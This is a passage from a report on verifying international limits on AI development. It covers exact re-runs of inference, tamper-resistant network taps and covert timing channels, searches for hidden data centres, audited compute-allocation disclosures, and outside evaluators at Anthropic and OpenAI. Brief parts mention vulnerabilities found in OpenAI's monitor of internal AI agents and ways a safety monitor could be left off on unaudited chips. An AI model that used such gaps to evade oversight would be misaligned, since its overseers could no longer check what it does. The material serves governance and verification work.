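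Wiping a machine's memory would destroy any half-trained model stored there. To wipe it, the verifier fills the machine with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the machine returns every piece quickly and correctly, it has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives, so wiping every few minutes does not look practical yet.

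Another approach is to limit hidden messages. It accepts that some undeclared work may happen but tries to stop the results from leaving. The operator might hide information in the timing of network traffic, in radio signals or on the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and deliberate interference could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, which is far easier than stopping them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights would take about 50 years, but sending a page of text describing an experiment's results would take about 16 seconds. The method could therefore keep a secretly trained model inside the building without stopping secret research.

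### Re-runs that differ slightly

Honest re-runs often give slightly different results because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling together. A tiny difference can change which word a model chooses next, which then changes the rest of its answer.

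The verifier could accept small differences, but an operator could use that tolerance to hide information in the output. Cankaya prefers to make the re-run exact by recording everything that affects the order in which the chips add numbers: the type of chip, the model's exact weights, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests in each batch). Only the batch size changes during normal service, and it is a single number. The operator also has to avoid operations in which the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

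With this information, ordinary processors can reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using software not yet designed for speed. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the system's designer and covers only inference. Training is harder to check because its traffic is much heavier. The tap would have to enclose a whole training cluster or sample the very fast links inside it. If exact re-runs prove impractical, statistical tests can still indicate whether a model probably produced an output as declared.

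### Trust in the measuring device

The operator also has to worry about the verifier's equipment, because it sits next to model weights and customers' data. Building one device that both governments trust would be very difficult. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for arms control and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can sabotage a processor in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even under an electron microscope.

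*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network tap that avoids the problem. Each side uses its own electronics and checks the other's. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter that sends the same light down two fibres. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

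The operator's equipment then re-sends the tap's messages, which removes any information hidden in their timing or in the light itself. The verifier gets a copy of the re-sent messages to check that the operator has not changed the hashes.

In Cankaya's wider design, the sealed group of computers follows the same principle. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a machine they trust, built from different parts, and no verdict leaves the group unless all three machines give the same result. A dishonest verifier could still deliberately make its machine give a different result and learn something from the missing verdict. Each such failure can leak one bit, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

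The design depends on strict physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor who entered, what they touched and whether anyone had added a cable or transmitter. The design also assumes that a cheating operator wants to stay undetected, so a modest chance of exposure on each attempt can be enough to deter cheating.

### What exists so far

Cankaya wants a system that operators could add to existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. These are requirements rather than forecasts, and nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

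Some components exist separately. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of network traffic, but it uses a programmable switch, and a treaty would probably need circuits that are harder to tamper with. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experimenting with memory wiping. Copying and storing network traffic is already routine at stock exchanges. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on such methods, so the field is active but still small.

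Security features inside chips could eventually replace much of this equipment. In confidential computing, a chip isolates a job and can sign a statement about the software it is running. Ansari reports that current versions for AI chips do not support jobs that use several chips at once, so they cannot be used for frontier training.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, could replace the sealed computers. A single A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is extremely slow, but it is less of an obstacle if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. By Cankaya's figures, 100 such chips could check about 11,000 requests a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests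 broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. The proofs also cannot yet reproduce exactly how AI chips round numbers.

### Everything recorded, little inspected

This counts as narrow monitoring only if the measure is how much the verifier learns. The taps record everything that passes through them, but the verifier sees only hashes and a few verdicts, which reveal much less than a developer's research plans would. The operator has to keep a growing archive of customers' conversations and internal work for as long as the agreement requires, and that archive would be a tempting target for thieves.

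Unlike footage of a fuel pond, the stored traffic could reveal almost anything about what a developer's models were doing. Cankaya considers this an advantage, arguing that totals such as training compute reveal too little to enforce rules about which models and uses are permitted. The sealed computers could also run AI inspectors that read samples of the traffic and judge their purpose.

To verify a simple limit on training, inspectors would need to establish only whether a job was training, which model it used and how much compute it took. A treaty could restrict them to those questions, but with different software, the same equipment could reveal much more. As a safeguard, the sealed computers used for these checks could run only programs that both sides had signed. An operator could then refuse a program that would expose its research, but it could also refuse one that would close a newly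 discovered loophole.

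## Finding data centres and chips that were never declared

A state's chip inventory can balance while it has another 29,000 chips in an undeclared building, just as Iraq's nuclear accounts balanced during its secret enrichment programme. The IAEA can at least use swipe samples to look for undeclared nuclear work, because a violator can hardly remove every particle of nuclear material.

Unlike nuclear work, computation leaves no telltale dust. Chips stop drawing power and producing heat when they stop running, and a wiped drive looks like any other. The lasting evidence is indirect: archived satellite pictures, electricity bills, the sales records of companies that make chips and cooling equipment, and the memories of people who worked at the site. A finished model might also reveal a project if it could do things that no declared training run explained, but the violation would already be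 complete.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because the other two involve chips that somebody already knows about.

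### How much power 29,000 chips need

A site with 29,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives roughly 150 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each. The chip itself uses less than half of that, and the servers and network use the rest. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, work out at 1.1 kilowatts each, close to the lower estimate. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the site would draw 29 to 44 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, and if they halved the power needed, the site would draw 15 to 22 MW.

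The 29,000-chip site would use as much electricity as a fair-sized town, but that is not much for heavy industry. An aluminium smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. The site would draw only 3% or 4% as much power as the gigawatt campuses that AI companies are now building.

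It could also sit inside one of those campuses. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's design checks to make sure a declared data centre has no hidden rooms of unlisted chips. Without such a check, the hidden chips' electricity use could pass for ordinary variation in the campus's total.

### What satellites can see

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts identify sites of at least 50 to 100 MW in images where each pixel covers half a metre or less. They look for long halls with pale, flat roofs, an electrical substation, rows of narrow backup generators, and cooling towers with round fans several feet across. A similar building with only lorry bays around it is probably a warehouse. However, some operators in hot countries put the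 substation indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors everywhere.

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about computing power, because it is hard to work out from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images cannot show the chips inside a building, but thinks they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity and for checking what companies say. Company announcements about the two sites it studied, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, did not always match what was happening there.

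Analysts already knew where those two sites were. Searching for an unknown site is harder, and the best public evidence on how well it works is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. In its test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

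Detection is likely to become harder at about that size because smaller sites use ordinary cooling equipment. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, and its upper power figures use the higher per-chip estimate from Teague and colleagues.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
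| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | A few air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

A 10,000-chip site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a 10,000-chip site would look unusual, though a 1,000-chip site would not stand out in this way.

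Thermal cameras are of limited help in finding undeclared data centres. The heat sensor on the Landsat-8 satellite has pixels 100 metres across, and the midday sun delivers about 10 MW to an area of that size, as much as a 10,000-chip site gives off. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, takes thermal images day and night with 3.5-metre pixels, which could pick out a single hot roof. But a hot roof shows only that a building is using a lot of energy, which is also true of foundries. Baker and colleagues expect infrared and other images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

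Cost also limits a blind search. Commercial satellite images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million. A government with its own satellites would not pay that price, but it would still need people or software to examine all the images. Drones and aircraft give a closer view of the same building exteriors, but the suspected state can refuse to let them in.

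### Electricity records and equipment orders

A data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon. With a power company's records, a verifier could list every large customer whose demand hardly varies. The list would also include cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. Inspectors could plausibly visit every listed site that draws more than 10 MW, but a hidden site drawing 100 kW would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

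Koopmanschap and Barten note that this method needs the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a project could withhold. An operator could also generate its own power, but that would leave other traces. A 35 MW site running on diesel generators at 40% efficiency would burn about 210,000 litres a day, or six large tanker loads. Gas turbines need a pipeline and have exhaust stacks that are visible in satellite images.

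In open societies, public records may be more useful than satellite images for finding data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American sites by combining satellite images with building permits and local legal documents. The catalogue covers only large sites and accounts for about 15% of the world's AI chips. But a verifier could not expect a government to publish the permits for a secret site.

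A data centre needs transformers, generators and cooling plant as well as chips, so the suppliers of this equipment hold another set of records. Baker and colleagues would collect suppliers' public statements and private documents. A report covered in Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* suggests a cruder signal. If foreign buyers had to wait unusually long for Chinese generators and transformers, China might be quietly diverting them to its own sites. Such a delay might reveal a national building programme of many gigawatts, but a single 35 MW site would not noticeably affect the world transformer market.

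### Working back from the factory

A verifier can also estimate how many chips are missing without knowing where any of them are. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unexplained, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is about 34 times the 29,000 chips that would worry a verifier.

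Customs data, which record only what exporters declare, have errors of a similar size. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The difference is enough for 45 sites with 29,000 chips each.

Secret chip production is a smaller worry for now. A secret factory would need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as well as memory and packaging that only a few firms supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think building one is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If a violation came to require far fewer chips, a small secret factory might become practical, but it would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied. Their analysis leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors, which a violator might also use.

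If inspectors control new production, the hidden stock can only shrink as chips wear out, so the search matters most when an agreement begins. But a government that saw the agreement coming would have had time to put chips aside.

### People who know

The best-known discoveries of secret weapons programmes came from human sources. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recall that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that has no inspection system. These cases are encouraging, but nobody knows how many programmes stayed secret. Discovery was also slow. Iran's work was exposed years after it began in the late 1990s, whereas 29,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run in 100 days.

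How soon somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each insider has a 0.5% chance of revealing the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 insiders, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 92%. With 50, it is 22%, rising to only 53% over three years. A government would also try to prevent leaks by choosing loyal staff, watching their families and not telling most employees what the machines were for. Smaller sites need fewer people, so insiders are less likely to expose them, just as physical detection methods are less likely to find them. But even a small project needs some skilled researchers.

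Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that inspectors who work inside AI companies and question their staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. That seems right for the companies they visit. Inspectors would never meet the staff of a secret site, but a verifier who tracked where leading researchers worked might notice that several had left their jobs and stopped publishing.

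A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another member, which may begin 12 hours after notification. According to Wasil and colleagues, the accused state cannot refuse. North Korea's refusal of a special nuclear inspection in 1993 shows why such a right matters, but also why a rule may not be enough. In 12 hours an operator could drive several hundred chips away in lorries. The transformers, pipes and heavy cabling would be harder to remove, and an empty shed with 10 MW of cooling would be hard to explain. This leftover equipment is probably the closest equivalent an AI inspector will have to the particles that nuclear inspectors collect on cotton cloths.

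### Under the sea and underground

Some people have suggested that a violator might hide its chips on the seabed, where seawater would cool them for free and satellites couldn't detect them. Companies have already run servers underwater on a small scale. Microsoft ran 864 off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates sealed capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues worked out what hiding 100,000 H100s this way would require and whether anyone would notice.

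The heat would be difficult to detect. The warming of the water depends on how much of it flows past:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

If a site 100 metres wide released 200 MW of heat into water that mixed to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a lake or a sheltered inlet the rise could reach 2.4 °C, so a site there would be harder to hide.

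Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could detect the cluster's hum from 5 to 20 km away. But the sensor would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast, and ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum.

Building and repairing the site would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suitable for power cables, and most carry transponders. The site would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 29,000-chip site would have an interruption about every 1.75 hours. Not all of these would need a technician,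 but reseating a loose optical connector does, and a diver can't do that inside a sealed capsule.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would do better to hide the chips on land. It could put them in a mine with its own power supply, or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention.

### Training across many small sites

A violator could also divide the chips among sites too small to notice. A site with 5,000 chips would draw between 5 and 7.5 MW, below the size at which Clymer's classifier began to work. The estimate that six such sites would finish a 10^26 run in 96 days assumed that the links between them caused no delay.

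In ordinary training, an update for a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights is 200 gigabytes, so sharing one between sites every second would take a connection of about 1,600 gigabits per second. Engineers have been reducing this requirement quickly. The AI research newsletter *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate sites with 100 times less bandwidth. That would reduce the connection to 16 gigabits per second, which a company can rent from a telephone operator.

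Developers have already carried out runs of this kind, though the early ones were small. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run processed a trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, it took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The chips were busy 83% of the time when training spanned continents and 96% when it stayed within the United States. A loss of 17% would lengthen the six-site run from 96 days to 116, which would hardly deter anyone. But that loss includes only the time chips spend waiting. Training may also make less progress per operation when sites exchange updates less often, and this further loss could grow with the size of the model and the number of sites.

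More sites also give a verifier more chances to find one. If a verifier has a 20% chance of finding each of six sites, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 74%. With 29 sites of 1,000 chips and a 5% chance for each, it is 77%. Splitting a project therefore helps the violator only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. Finding one site might also lead inspectors to the others through its network connections or staff.

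### How much could stay hidden

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects that the American and Chinese governments could find 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A, its proposal for a joint regime. This is mostly because big data centres are hard to hide and customer records lead to the rest. Even if a government used the remaining 1.5% to build the most dangerous military AI it could, the group calculates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

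The estimate assumes that the two countries also control all new chips, move the known ones into data centres that both can audit, and keep developing AI together under a rising limit, so that a country that cheats falls behind. The estimate would be much less reassuring for a ban on single training runs. China had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or some 3 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 45,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 run in about two months. The same percentage of American capacity would be 225,000 chips, enough for such a run in two weeks.

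*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is also optimistic. It finds that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, with serious effort and no speculative technology. But the scheme it describes involves installing equipment in data centres, so somebody has to find them first. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about deliberate concealment. They think a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they do not think a verifier could fully rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

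Much of this disagreement is about timing. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a project that needs 29,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in less than two years, and its cooling equipment would no longer stand out. The optimists' case is strongest at the start of that period. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements between governments that do not trust each other become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model. Plan A is meant to finish its work before then.

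Even today, a verifier can rely on a data centre's size to find it only if the violator is in a hurry. About 4,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two years, drawing 4 to 6 MW in a building that satellite analysts would probably overlook. While the leading companies are advancing quickly, a model trained this slowly would be obsolete before it was finished. A successful pause would remove that drawback and so make small, slow projects more attractive. The verifier's best chance of catching one would be to notice that the chips were missing before they reached the building.

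## Monitoring the developer broadly

Even if a verifier found every hidden data centre, it could miss dangerous work done on chips that a company had declared. The company could discover a better training method, use its newest model to design the next one, or switch a cluster from testing safeguards to improving capabilities without installing another chip. Broad monitoring is meant to catch activities like these.

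### What a few compute signals miss

Compute limits only loosely restrain research on algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute used doubled every year, so large experiments seem to be becoming more important. Even so, Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such research much.

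Developers also use new models internally before they release them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that anyone who watches only product launches misses this period, when a model may already be helping to build its successor. Internal use would not change a chip inventory, and from outside, the inference would look like service to customers.

A correct technical record of a job does not reveal its purpose. Two reinforcement learning jobs might use the same chips and almost the same code, one to make a model better at writing training software and the other to make it admit its mistakes. Re-running samples of the computation would confirm that both jobs ran as declared, but someone would still have to look at the tasks and judge what each job was for.

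The IAEA made a similar adjustment after Iraq, when the Additional Protocol extended states' declarations to research.

### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies regularly publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. Dean and Larsen set out the procedure in four steps.

1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the entry also names the owner, the code and the datasets, and links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that it started. For inference, the entry gives the account, the model and the number of tokens, and states whether the output feeds into training.
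2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that does both, such as safety research that also makes models more capable, counts as capabilities work. The company converts its different chips to a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance in spares and new racks.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, in which larger projects have a proportionally higher chance of selection.
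4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The example figures show how a company's accounts might change if it agreed to slow down.

| Use of compute | Normal development | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
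| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together give the 66% and 20% that Dean and Larsen count as capabilities compute.

The sample of project descriptions could be a surprisingly strong check. Suppose a company with a million chips follows the slowdown column and disguises a 29,000-chip training run as safety research. The run would use 26% of the 110,000 chips in that category, so 30 random picks would almost certainly include it. If better algorithms reduced the run to 800 chips, the chance of including it would be only 20% for a single disclosure, but 78% across the seven disclosures published during a 100-day run. The auditor would still have to notice that the description was false.

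Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

### Why most limits would need the accounts

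Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development short of shutting off the chips needs accounts of this kind, including limits that do not mention compute.

To check that a company was obeying a rule to wait some months before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to establish that none of the company's internal workloads was running the model, that the company had not passed off internal work as service to customers, and that the audit covered all its chips. The auditor would also have to look for indirect routes, since an outside account might use a released model to do AI research and pass the results back to the company, or the company might do its research with a competitor's model. Similarly, a company that had to run a safety monitor on its AI agents could leave the monitor off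 on unaudited chips.

Lifland also argues that limits should slow research as well as training runs, so that unused improvements don't build up as they could under a limit on pretraining loss.

Lifland claims only medium confidence in this, but the basic point is hard to dispute, because a company can ignore any rule when it uses chips that nobody monitors. That is a reason to account for every chip, but not necessarily to classify every job by purpose. To enforce a ban on unapproved training runs, a verifier has to know which jobs are training and how large they are. It needs to know their purpose only if the rule depends on it, as a cap on capabilities research does.

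### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. Their biggest worries include companies using outside compute and labelling capabilities research as something else.

Even if extra auditing reduced the error to about 6%, as they hope, that would be 60,000 chips at a company with a million, about twice the number needed for the 29,000-chip run.

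The shares can be wrong, however, even if the company hid no training run. The error might come from thousands of small logged jobs whose purpose is debatable, or from a poor conversion between types of chip. An inspector could look up those jobs and confirm that none broke the limit on training. Errors can also cancel out. If a company labels 3% of its compute as safety research when it was really capabilities research, and mislabels another 3% the other way around, the published shares will still be right.

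Conversely, accurate shares could still conceal a prohibited run. In the example, 640,000 of a million chips do capabilities research under normal development. A run on 29,000 of them would use less than 5% of that category and would not change any published figure. The auditor would have to examine individual jobs to find it.

The most serious error is chip time with no log entry. Auditors should probably report it separately from logged work with a doubtful label. Doubtful labels on 6% of chip time may be tolerable in a slowdown, but if 6% of the time on a million chips were unlogged, that would be enough for two prohibited runs at once.

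A cap on research would still have most of its effect with an error of this size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and total compute stay the same, cutting the research share of compute from 66% to 20% slows progress to 58% of its original speed. A company that secretly used six percentage points more, or 26%, would progress at 66% of the original speed, so the cheating would undo less than a fifth of the slowdown. The slowdown might be larger, because AI agents now do some of the labour and their compute would count towards the cap.

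### What Anthropic has published

No developer has yet adopted the full procedure, but Anthropic has released some of the same information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes three measurements and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. The measurements cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, and how the company allocates compute.

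Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company distinguishes this from work in which AI collaborates with people (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

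In the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The 12% is not directly comparable with the 26%, which comes from an August snapshot and does not measure compute. But the two figures suggest that AI could lead a large part of a company's research while using a modest part of its research compute. If so, a cap on AI agents' compute would have to be quite low to have much effect.

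The safety figure is close to the one in Dean and Larsen's example of normal development, where non-capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, also about 6%. In their slowdown, it would take 11 of 30, or 37%. Data from a single week in July gives outsiders a starting point, but they would need regular figures to see whether a company that had promised a slowdown was moving towards 37%.

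### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and committed Anthropic to doing the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

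Evaluators with inside access have already found problems that counting chips would not reveal. Bot Mutiny, an AI news site, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

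METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

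METR's largest study of this kind ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. The study's main question was how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

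| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

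Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

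Private access changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months after the July date. A 29,000-chip run takes 100 days, so a verifier enforcing a limit would have to report much faster.

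The study lacked some of the evidence most useful for a compute rule. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Tadepalli has since argued that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate from training compute. Audited figures for research compute over time would help to settle the disagreement.

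In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The main complaints are that METR has too few staff, that it is socially close to the companies it assesses, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. During the Anthropic study, a METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who did not have the same conflict.

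METR's public criticism of the redactions counts against the suggestion that METR simply protects Anthropic. But METR also admits that such criticism could affect its future access to companies, which supports Gyges's point about authority. The IAEA keeps commercial secrets too, and states still accept many of its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. But the IAEA's right to inspect comes from an agreement with the state, so a state that cancels a check has to answer to the Board of Governors, while Anthropic could drop METR's check of its compute without answering to anyone.

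### What cloud companies know about their customers

A developer's own log is easier to trust if someone else keeps a second record. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so cloud companies' bills could serve as that record. If a developer's log covered a million chips and the bills covered 1.1 million, an auditor would know, without reading any job descriptions, that 100,000 chips were missing from the log.

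Public estimates are too imprecise to replace the bills. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* focuses on the leading developers, but outsiders' estimates have wide margins of error. If an estimate could be wrong by a quarter, a company with 1.2 million chips could leave 300,000 out of its accounts without contradicting the estimate. Bills would be a weaker check on Google, which both rents out computing power and develops its own models.

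Cloud companies could also help find developers that publish no accounts. Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American cloud providers, which would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks.

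Such checks could close a gap in the November 2026 rule on remote use, which lets a Chinese company stay under the threshold by renting from many unconnected data centres. A regulator that received customer records from all the data centres could add up the chips the company rented. The company might rent through dozens of subsidiaries with different names, so cloud providers would have to find out who owned each customer, as banks do. Even then, a provider would know who had rented the chips and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer used them for.

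### Secrets, privacy and power

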